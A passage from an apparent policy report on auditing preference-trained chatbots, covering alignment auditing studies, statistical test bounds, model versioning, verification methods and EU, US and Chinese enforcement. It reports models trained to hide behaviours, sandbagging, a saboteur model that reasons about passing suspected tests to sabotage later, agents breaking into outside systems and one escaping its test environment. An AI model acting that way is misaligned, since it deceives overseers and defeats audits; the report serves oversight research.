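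The researchers still found a clue in the model's internal activity by using a sparse autoencoder, which separates this activity into patterns called features. One feature became active when the model added an unnecessary decimal point, recommended a film or exploited several other biases. It also responded to chemistry and other technical text, so a team that didn't already know the answer might have overlooked it.

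### Results from automated audits

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Researchers therefore use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, reports that an agent solved the original game in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The most important tools read the model's internal activity and searched the training data.

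Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the test much broader. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and trained all of them not to confess. An agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. These are some of the results:

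| What the agent had, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that chooses the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of an automated red-teaming run | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

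The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, but they require control over the start of the model's reply or the ability to send text without the usual division into turns. Public chat windows allow neither, so a rule that grants "query access" should explicitly include both. White-box tools, which use the model's internals, helped with some models and hindered with others. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

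These findings seem to contradict the earlier game, in which the team that could only query the model lost. However, the agents in AuditBench only had to name a behaviour, while the human teams were looking for the aim behind it. The AuditBench agents also had no training data to search. Their success rates probably overstate how useful they would be to a regulator, who could do little with ten accusations if nine were false. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrowly planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge from ordinary training.

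The automated agent did not reliably detect every form of sycophancy. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 17 of 64 attempts to identify the models that defer to mistaken users. That rose to 41 with the red-teaming summaries, even though the summaries lowered its overall success rate.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of Anthropic's audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, but the auditor's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had almost always flagged sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging hid those warnings because the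 harmless models also behaved erratically.

Developers usually publish average scores. The GPAI Code also asks for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 1% of conversations showed a problem, five random ones would include at least one of them only about 5% of the time. Developers must also include any conversations that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can request a larger sample, which it would have good reason to do routinely.

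The saboteurs in that experiment had no training in concealment. Models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform on tests, have been harder to catch. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that an auditing team correctly classified only one of five models in a 2025 game that mixed sandbagging models with harmless ones. The study behind that game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), cautions that a single team's result can't establish a detection rate.

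Kocher and colleagues offer a way to look for effects of training without knowing what to ask. They run the models from before and after fine-tuning on the same ordinary web text and compare the raw scores that each gives to every possible next token:

$$\Delta_v(x)=\ell_v^{\text{after}}(x)-\ell_v^{\text{before}}(x)$$

Here $\ell_v(x)$ is the score for token $v$ after text $x$. The method then finds the tokens whose scores most often rise the most. If a developer has fine-tuned a model on documents about baking, the score for "cake" may rise even in text about something else. On the model with 52 planted biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of them.

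This method requires only grey-box access, so a developer could supply the scores without sharing the weights. But it needs access to the starting model as well as the finished one, and someone still has to interpret the words. Full post-training changes far more than one narrow topic, so the useful words may be hard to find among many others.

An auditor with access to the reward model can search it directly for biases. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine possible biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favoured answers with redundant spacing or invented content. The bias toward invented content would reward the tenant's chatbot for making up a statute.

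### How many tests would be enough

Suppose an auditor asks the chatbot $n$ independent questions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A test of 300 questions with no failures therefore leaves open a failure rate of up to 1%, and one of 1,000 questions, the minimum sample in China's safety test, leaves open a rate of up to 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by $n$, and the auditor needs about 4.7 million tests to rule out the same rate. At one failure in a million, a service that answered 100 million questions a day would still fail 100 times a day.

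Someone also has to judge the answers. At one minute each, three million answers would take a person about 25 years of full-time work, so an AI judge would have to do most of the judging. If it wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand, people would have about 3,000 false alarms to check. Any failures the judge missed would weaken the bound.

The tests must also be independent. An auditor could produce three million questions by rewording 1,000 originals 3,000 times each. If the chatbot treats every version of a question alike, the auditor has in effect run only 1,000 tests, and the bound is 0.3%.

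Even three million independent tests don't measure how the chatbot handles kinds of questions that the auditor left out. Suppose 1% of tenants write in a language missing from the test, and the chatbot misstates the law to half of them. Its failure rate in use is then 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the one in a million that the test seemed to establish.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs refused an unauthorised order after reasoning that, if this was a test, refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. Let $t$ be the share of tests that a model recognises and therefore passes, and $s$ the share of failures that the judge catches. If both are independent of the questions asked, the bound becomes:

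$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{n\,s\,(1-t)}$$

If auditors run three million tests, the judge catches 80% of failures and the model recognises 90% of tests, then finding no failures rules out only failure rates above about one in 80,000. If the model recognises every test, running more tests will not help. Auditors can estimate the share of failures the judge catches ($s$) by giving it known failures, but they have no comparably reliable way to measure the share of tests the model recognises ($t$).

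Deliberate attacks find rare failures much faster than random questions do, but they don't reveal how often those failures happen in ordinary use or what a better attack would find. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could in principle provide evidence that a failure can't occur, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judged it very far from providing the confidence this would require.

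### Changes after the audit

The chatbot that tenants use in April may differ from the one audited in March. In *Silent Updates*, published in August, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders could detect such a change. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on 29 questions about versions, change logs, retirement of old models and safety tests. They used only public documents, terms of service and ordinary access to the models, and checked archived web pages from four earlier dates. They also scored seven companies that host models on four further questions.

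The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23, and Meta lowest with 8. The details are more informative than the totals:

| What the company provides | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which version each general name points to | 2 of 9 |
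| Safety results that name the exact version tested | 1 of 9, partially |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which dated versions they belong to, although customers can select a dated version. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated version its chatbot used. Six of the nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

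The study measured disclosure, so a low score isn't evidence that a company secretly changed anything. One person did the scoring, and the second author then checked the evidence. Other researchers have developed inexpensive ways to detect changes by querying a model repeatedly, but these methods can't identify the cause of a change or show which safety report still applies.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for new duties. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a new evaluation. A measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter would require a logged notice. The second trigger fits preference fine-tuning best, because a model can start flattering people without becoming more capable or refusing less. The fixed set would have to include prompts likely to elicit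 flattery, and developers could train the model not to flatter on any prompts they knew.

The GPAI Code already requires developers to update their report to the AI Office before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines their case for the model's safety. They must also generally update the report every six months for their most capable models. Neither duty lets members of the public match a report to the model they are using.

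At least one company, the model host Replicate, has shown that a firmer link between a model's label and its files is possible. It labels each version with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the files. Changing any part of a file changes the hash, so an auditor can record the hash and check later whether it is the same. But the company supplies the hash, so a dishonest host could display the old one while running a different model.

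### Proof by cryptography or secure hardware

Researchers have proposed several ways to make such claims checkable without relying on the developer's honesty or exposing its secrets:

| Method | What it proves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a hash of a dataset | That nobody has altered the data since that date | Almost nothing |
| Re-running parts of training | That the recorded data and code lead from one saved copy of the model to the next | A share of the original computing, plus access to the data |
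| Zero-knowledge proof | That a fixed but secret model produced a certain result | Very heavy computation |
| Secure hardware | That certain code ran on certain inputs inside a protected chip | Some loss of speed, and trust in the chip's maker |

A hash alone doesn't show that the developer trained on the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a developer could prove this by handing over the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier would re-run selected stretches of training and check that each ended at the next saved copy. Another check takes less computation. Models temporarily memorise some of what they have just seen, so a saved copy should do slightly better on recent data. For reinforcement learning, the developer would also need to save the model's answers and their scores. Re-running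 5% of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 would take about 7,350 GPU-hours.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify a calculation without seeing its secret parts. A developer could prove that a particular model achieved a particular score without revealing the weights. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, produced such a proof for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving the three million runs needed to rule out a one-in-a-million failure would take one machine about 86 years, and longer for a larger model.

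Secure hardware is far faster. The chip hides its contents from the machine's owner and signs a statement of what it ran. An auditor could submit secret test questions, the developer could submit its secret weights, and both would receive a score they could trust. However, researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into such chips. The GPAI Code already lists this hardware among its measures against weight theft, so some developers may already have part of the equipment.

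None of these methods can show that the data was good. If annotators with no knowledge of housing law made all 33,000 choices used to train the tenant's chatbot, a proof that the developer trained on those choices would still be valid. The proof covers only the training computation, so it cannot reveal whether the annotators rushed or copied answers from another chatbot. Similarly, proof of a test score does not show that the questions were hard enough. Proof that a dataset was used in training also does not rule out further training afterwards, unless the chain of proofs extends to the version that people use.

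Before training began, a developer could publish hashes of its preference comparisons, annotator instructions and time logs. This is the cheapest way to make preference data verifiable, and it may be the most useful. If a tenant complained a year later, an inspector could use the hashes to check that nobody had changed the records since, though the records could have been false from the start.

### Access terms in the European Code

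Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's Safety and Security Chapter says that evaluators of models with systemic risk should receive, "as appropriate", access to the model's internal activity, gradients (which show how small changes would affect its output), raw scores and written reasoning. They should also have access to the version with the fewest safety measures, which helps them distinguish the model's own behaviour from the effect of its filters. Evaluators should get the model specification, relevant training data, test sets and past results, with enough time, computing power and engineering help to use them.

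These terms go well beyond query access. They don't list reward models, annotator instructions or copies saved during training, although "other technical details" could cover some of these. The phrase "as appropriate" also lets the developer argue that an evaluator doesn't need a particular item.

With two exceptions, Appendix 3.5 requires developers to involve independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, and on the same terms. The outside evaluators must have expertise in the risk, handle information securely and agree to protect commercial secrets. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

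The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on tests of relevant capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and it must have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. A developer might know of no difference because it never looked for a change in flattery or refusals. A reference model that was on the market before the Code's publication needn't have been through the Code's full assessment, but the developer must have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

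The second exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The appendix sets no minimum fee, so a developer could offer terms that few qualified people would accept. It would still have to justify the lack of an outside evaluator in its report to the AI Office.

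Once a model is released, Measure 3.5 requires its developer to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning and its least restricted version, again unless the model counts as similarly safe. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections would shield chosen evaluators from the kind of benchmarking restrictions Abraham and Bucknall found. All these provisions concern systemic risks, so they would rarely help someone investigating bad advice about deposits.

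Developers often object that deeper access could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run tests through a specialised interface without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's premises. As precedents, they cite nuclear inspectors, who work on site, and financial auditors, who handle confidential records under legal duties. They also suggest that staff who move to a rival may be a greater risk than auditors.

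### What each kind of access can settle

The finished model's weights don't include the reward model or the starting model, so the white-box column below assumes the developer supplies both where they exist.

| Failure | Black-box access | White-box access | Process access | What no present method settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator error | Mistakes in the finished model's answers, but not whether annotators caused them | Which kinds of wrong answer training came to favour | The error rate in a re-judged sample; time spent, instructions and patterns of disagreement | The right label where experts disagree on principle or nobody can check the answer |
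| Reward misspecification | Symptoms such as invented citations, or shortcuts on tasks that tempt the model | Whether a known fault raises the reward score; some biases nobody had thought to look for | Which text each reward was based on; where quality stopped improving across saved copies | Whether auditors have found every bias; whether approved answers actually help people |
| Sycophancy | How often answers change when test users state an opinion or object | Differences in internal activity between kinds of flattery, which may point to a remedy | The weight given to users' ratings; testers' warnings that managers overruled | How often it happens in real use if the model recognises tests |
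| Shallow safety behaviour | Refusal rates for plain requests and known attacks; whether the model continues a harmful answer, if the interface allows this | How far into an answer safety training changed the model; how much fine-tuning removes its refusals | Whether training included recovery from harmful openings; results of earlier tests | Whether some untried attack or later fine-tuning would defeat the refusals |

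## Who can demand the evidence and enforce the rules

An outside evaluator can re-judge the comparisons behind the tenant's chatbot only if somebody can make the developer hand them over. The European Commission has had the power to demand evidence about general-purpose models since August 2026. California and New York rely mostly on what developers publish, the White House has obtained voluntary promises, and China requires evidence before a service opens to the public.

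| Regime | Who produces evidence, and for whom | When | Who checks it | Penalty for falsehood or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Providers, for the AI Office | On request; for models with systemic risk, also at release and after material changes | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers, mainly for the public | With each new or substantially modified model | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
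| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, for the public and a state office | From January 1, 2027 | The state office; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Six companies, for their auditors and boards | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026 | An auditor each company chooses | None |
| China's generative AI rules | Companies serving the public, for the cyberspace regulator | Before launch, and during inspections | The regulator | Loss of the filing, suspension of the service, small fines |

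### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The AI Office carries out the Commission's enforcement.

The AI Office's first power is to ask for documents. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* reproduces the provision, which covers the documentation the Act already requires and any additional information needed to assess compliance. The additional information matters more for preference fine-tuning, because a developer can fill in the EU's documentation form with one sentence about human preferences. The AI Office can then ask for the loss function, the reward model's test results or the annotators' instructions.

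Each request must still relate to a duty in the Act. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, which gives the AI Office broad grounds for requesting information from them. If the tenant's chatbot runs on a model without systemic risk, the office would struggle to justify requesting the annotators' time logs.

The second power is to examine the model itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the office can do this when the documents were not enough to assess compliance or when it is investigating systemic risks. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record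 what the evaluators do, so the developer can't learn the test questions and train on them. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives August 10, 2026 as the date these rules enter into force.

The regulation doesn't mention reward models, annotation records or copies of the model saved during training. The Commission could argue that it should have access to all of these because the developer's employees do. The developer could reply that Article 92 covers access to a general-purpose model, and that its reward model is a separate model it never put on the market. Until someone tests these arguments, the AI Office would do better to request the reward model's results as documents.

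The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider for refusing access or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", whether deliberately or negligently. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. If the AI Office asked what signal a developer had trained its chatbot to maximise, the answer "human values" would at least be incomplete.

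Besides fines, the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, a Commission spokesman said in September 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement.

The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine. A request for documents restarts that period, though the total can't normally exceed ten years. Under the GPAI Code, developers keep old versions of the documentation form for ten years after a model's release, but the Code sets no such period for the preference comparisons. An investigator in the sixth year could therefore find only a summary of data that no longer exists.

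People outside the Commission can prompt an investigation. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three channels that opened in August: one for complaints from anyone, one for companies that build on a model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. A housing charity could use the second if the model's documentation was inadequate. An annotator, even one employed by a labelling contractor, could try the third if they knew that the developer had described hurried crowdworkers as housing lawyers.

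### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

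In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, links the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic with two incidents in which the companies' AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Human feedback is not among the publicly reported subjects of the requests, and the Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider yet.

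Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, one of which began when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment. If the Act doesn't cover what happens while a developer tests a model, it is also unlikely to cover a training error like Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning, which affected a model that no customer ever used.

Enforcement starts later for older models. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the start date as August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025. These include GPT-4o, whose flattering update appeared in April 2025.

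Most of the largest Western developers have accepted the GPAI Code. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all of it, and xAI had signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so signing can affect the amount.

### When more training requires a new report

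Measure 7.6 of the Code requires a developer to update the AI Office once it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined a model's safety case. The measure gives further post-training as an example of such a change. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish a new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the new version.

The updated report must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. The most capable models need an updated report every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a stronger model will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe to a reference model.

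The duty depends on what the developer knows. A developer with good A/B results and no sycophancy test, like OpenAI before its April 2025 update, could sincerely conclude that nothing had undermined its safety case and release a flattering model without filing a new report. The AI Office might then learn of the change from the next six-monthly report, long after users had noticed it.

Abraham and Bucknall propose using measurable drift in a model's answers to fixed prompts as the trigger, which would close part of this gap. The AI Office would no longer rely on the developer to suspect a problem first, though it could still decide that a particular change was harmless.

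### High-risk systems

The AI Act is more explicit about labels in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must document their labelling procedures and examine their data for biases. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed these rules to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports the same months.

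The delay matters less for preference fine-tuning than it seems to. A company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's chatbot has records of its own labels but not of the comparisons used to train the underlying model, and the EU's documentation form gives it no right to see the entry on the training process. The tenant's chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, because the relevant category covers AI that helps courts and judges, not private legal advice.

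National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and many are not ready. 高 notes that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, although the deadline was in August 2025.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total, but the statute otherwise barely addresses training methods. It doesn't require developers to disclose who the annotators were, what the reward measured or how the developer handled disagreement.

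Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. For each new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer's framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so much depends on the developer's judgement, as it does under Measure 7.6.

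SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that flattered thousands of vulnerable users could do great harm without meeting this definition, because it would harm them one at a time.

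The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A voluntary promise can therefore become enforceable. If a developer's framework commits it to testing the model's refusals after every round of fine-tuning, skipping a test breaks the law. A cautious lawyer might advise the developer to leave that promise out of the framework.

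The size of the penalty also affects whether developers comply. Suppose a developer could save $5 million by skipping a set of tests and expects a one-in-ten chance of being caught. In California, the expected penalty for a single violation would be at most $100,000. Under the EU's maximum fine, it would be €30 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to both figures, and the Commission would rarely impose the maximum, but only the European fine is large enough to affect the decision by itself.

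New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53, including the revenue threshold and the focus on catastrophic risk. It is stricter in some respects: developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and penalties for violations after the first can reach $3 million. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Because this office can issue regulations, it is the most likely source in either state of more detailed questions about training, though only as they relate to catastrophic risk.

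Neither statute gives officials a right like the AI Office's to access a model and test it. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but not an annotator at a contractor in Nairobi or Manila.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (owned by SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The task force that oversees it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

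Each company promises four layers of control, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which closely paraphrases the accord. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same thing. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems found.

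On December 3 the White House announced that the companies will hire their auditors and publish a plan for their technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold the first board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors could also start work a month before the standards exist.

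The auditors' remit is still unclear. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are to be hired "to monitor model safety", while under the Accord they assess whether the company's controls operate as intended. To see how these jobs differ, suppose a developer's control is a weekly sycophancy test that never includes a user who objects to a correct answer. An auditor could check that control by confirming that the test ran every week and that managers read the results, but monitoring the model would require finding out whether it flatters people.

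The Accord covers alignment during training, so an auditor could reasonably ask about reward hacking. But it does not entitle the auditor to see comparisons, rubrics or reward models. The findings go to the board, with no duty to publish them or send them to the government. The promises may still have some legal effect. If a company advertised its independent audit but never let the auditor see anything important, the FTC or a state attorney general could argue that it had deceived its customers.

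In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further and outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Evaluators inside a laboratory could catch failures that leave no trace in a finished product. For example, one who could read the configuration of Google's faulty run might have noticed which text the penalty covered. But the proposal would have to specify their access, since evaluators with no right to open the training code would see little more than those outside.

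David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. Hosting evaluators would burden a small laboratory more than it would Anthropic. A revenue threshold like those in California and New York would address much of that objection, but large companies could still end up writing the tests.

### How China gives its standards force

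China's standards for annotation and safety are formally recommendations, but they gain force from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, binding rules that took effect in August 2023. Under the Measures, a company must complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most general chatbots.

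The company submits its application to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the national administration also reviews it. The application includes a security self-assessment, the annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. GB/T 45654-2025 sets the pass marks for the self-assessment, so a company that ignored this "recommended" standard would have trouble showing that its service was ready. Officials can also test the model themselves. A company whose app only connects to a model that has already been through this process follows a shorter procedure called registration.

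The Measures require developers to write clear annotation rules, train annotators and check samples of their work. During an inspection, developers must explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their annotation rules and how their algorithms work. An inspector could use the requirement to explain algorithms to ask about the reward, though nothing specifically requires developers to file it.

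The fines are small, and for a company that depends on its chatbot for income, suspension is the more serious penalty. Under the separate algorithm filing rules that the Measures rely on, a company that files false material faces a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The regulator can also cancel the filing, and under the Measures it can suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct a violation.

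Reviewing a service before launch produces evidence when it is most useful, but it also gives officials control over what the chatbot may say. The annotation rules that developers file with the regulator must address political content as well as accuracy. Another country could require developers to file these rules before release without requiring official approval to launch.

### Which failures the rules reach

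| Regime | Annotators | Reward | Stated behaviour | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Annotation methods, briefly | What the model is "designed to optimise for" | Yes, with systemic risk | Yes, with systemic risk, but no pass mark |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Labelling procedures | What the system is designed to optimise for | Intended purpose | Yes, for the whole system |
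| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | Intended uses and restrictions only | Safeguards against catastrophic risk |
| White House Accord | No | Only if the auditor treats it as part of alignment | No | Whether the company's own controls work |
| China | Rules, training and checks | Only through questions about algorithms during an inspection | The state's list of risks, not the developer's specification | Pass marks for plain questions |

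Coverage is weakest in the reward column. Only the EU asks about the reward in writing, and a developer can answer by stating its goal instead of what it measured. China is strongest on annotators, and the EU is strongest on stated behaviour and attacks. A developer that sold its chatbot in all these places would have to give the Chinese regulator its annotation rules and the AI Office its model specification. It might never have to show anyone how its reward model scores an answer that cites an invented statute.

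### Trade secrets

Developers spend heavily on preference data, and a competitor could learn a lot from their rubrics. European law protects them by keeping most evidence confidential. Under the implementing regulation, companies can mark business secrets in the file, but must justify each claim if the Commission asks. If they don't, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. When one company's documents matter to a case against another, a small group of outside lawyers and technical experts can read them in full but can't show them to their client.

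SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information from what they publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing but can't judge whether the reason is good. A rule could let a regulator read the unredacted version and publish only whether it agreed with the redactions.

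In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution can require the government to compensate a company if it reveals the company's trade secrets after promising confidentiality. The Court also held that a company has no such claim if it submits data knowing that the law allows disclosure. A legislature that wants annotator instructions made public should therefore say so before developers file them.

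### Free speech

American developers can also object that a disclosure law forces them to speak, but courts have been fairly tolerant of laws that require businesses to state facts. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can generally require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome.

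Courts have been less willing to uphold requirements to express a judgement. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California found that parts of two state laws were likely unconstitutional. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it objected to requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to requiring online businesses to assess the harm their products might do to children. The second law required businesses to give these assessments to the attorney general on request but not to publish them, so confidential filing does not by itself remove the constitutional problem.

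AI disclosure laws now face the same argument. xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, its law on training data summaries, claiming the law compelled speech and took trade secrets. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued. A December 2025 executive order also required the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

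The decisions suggest that a duty should require facts, such as how many comparisons a developer discarded and under which rule, rather than opinions on contested subjects, such as whether its reward model is fair to minorities. Most of the evidence that matters for preference fine-tuning is factual: loss functions, agreement rates, the weight given to users' ratings, and the text that each penalty covers. Questions about expected risks, which Casper and colleagues also wanted answered, are more open to legal challenge. A regulator could instead ask for the raw test results and judge the risks itself.

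### Independent auditors and competent regulators

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships, explain their methods and state what they left out. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers would gain from rules that favour established firms, but anyone who reads the Accord can confirm the omission.

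An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. European rules reduce this problem by having the Commission appoint its own experts. When choosing them, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and contracts with the developer or its rivals over at least the previous 12 months. Developers may object to an expert but can't veto one. These safeguards apply only to experts the Commission appoints, not to evaluators that developers hire under the Code.

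Strict independence requirements make experts harder to find, because few people understand reward models well and many of them have worked for a large laboratory. A 12-month limit excludes fewer of them than a lifetime ban would. The Commission can also keep a standing list of experts so that it doesn't have to search for them during an investigation.

The AI Office's evaluation unit, which has to read what the experts produce, had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If 15 companies have models with systemic risk, that is a little over two people per company, and the staff also have to deal with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

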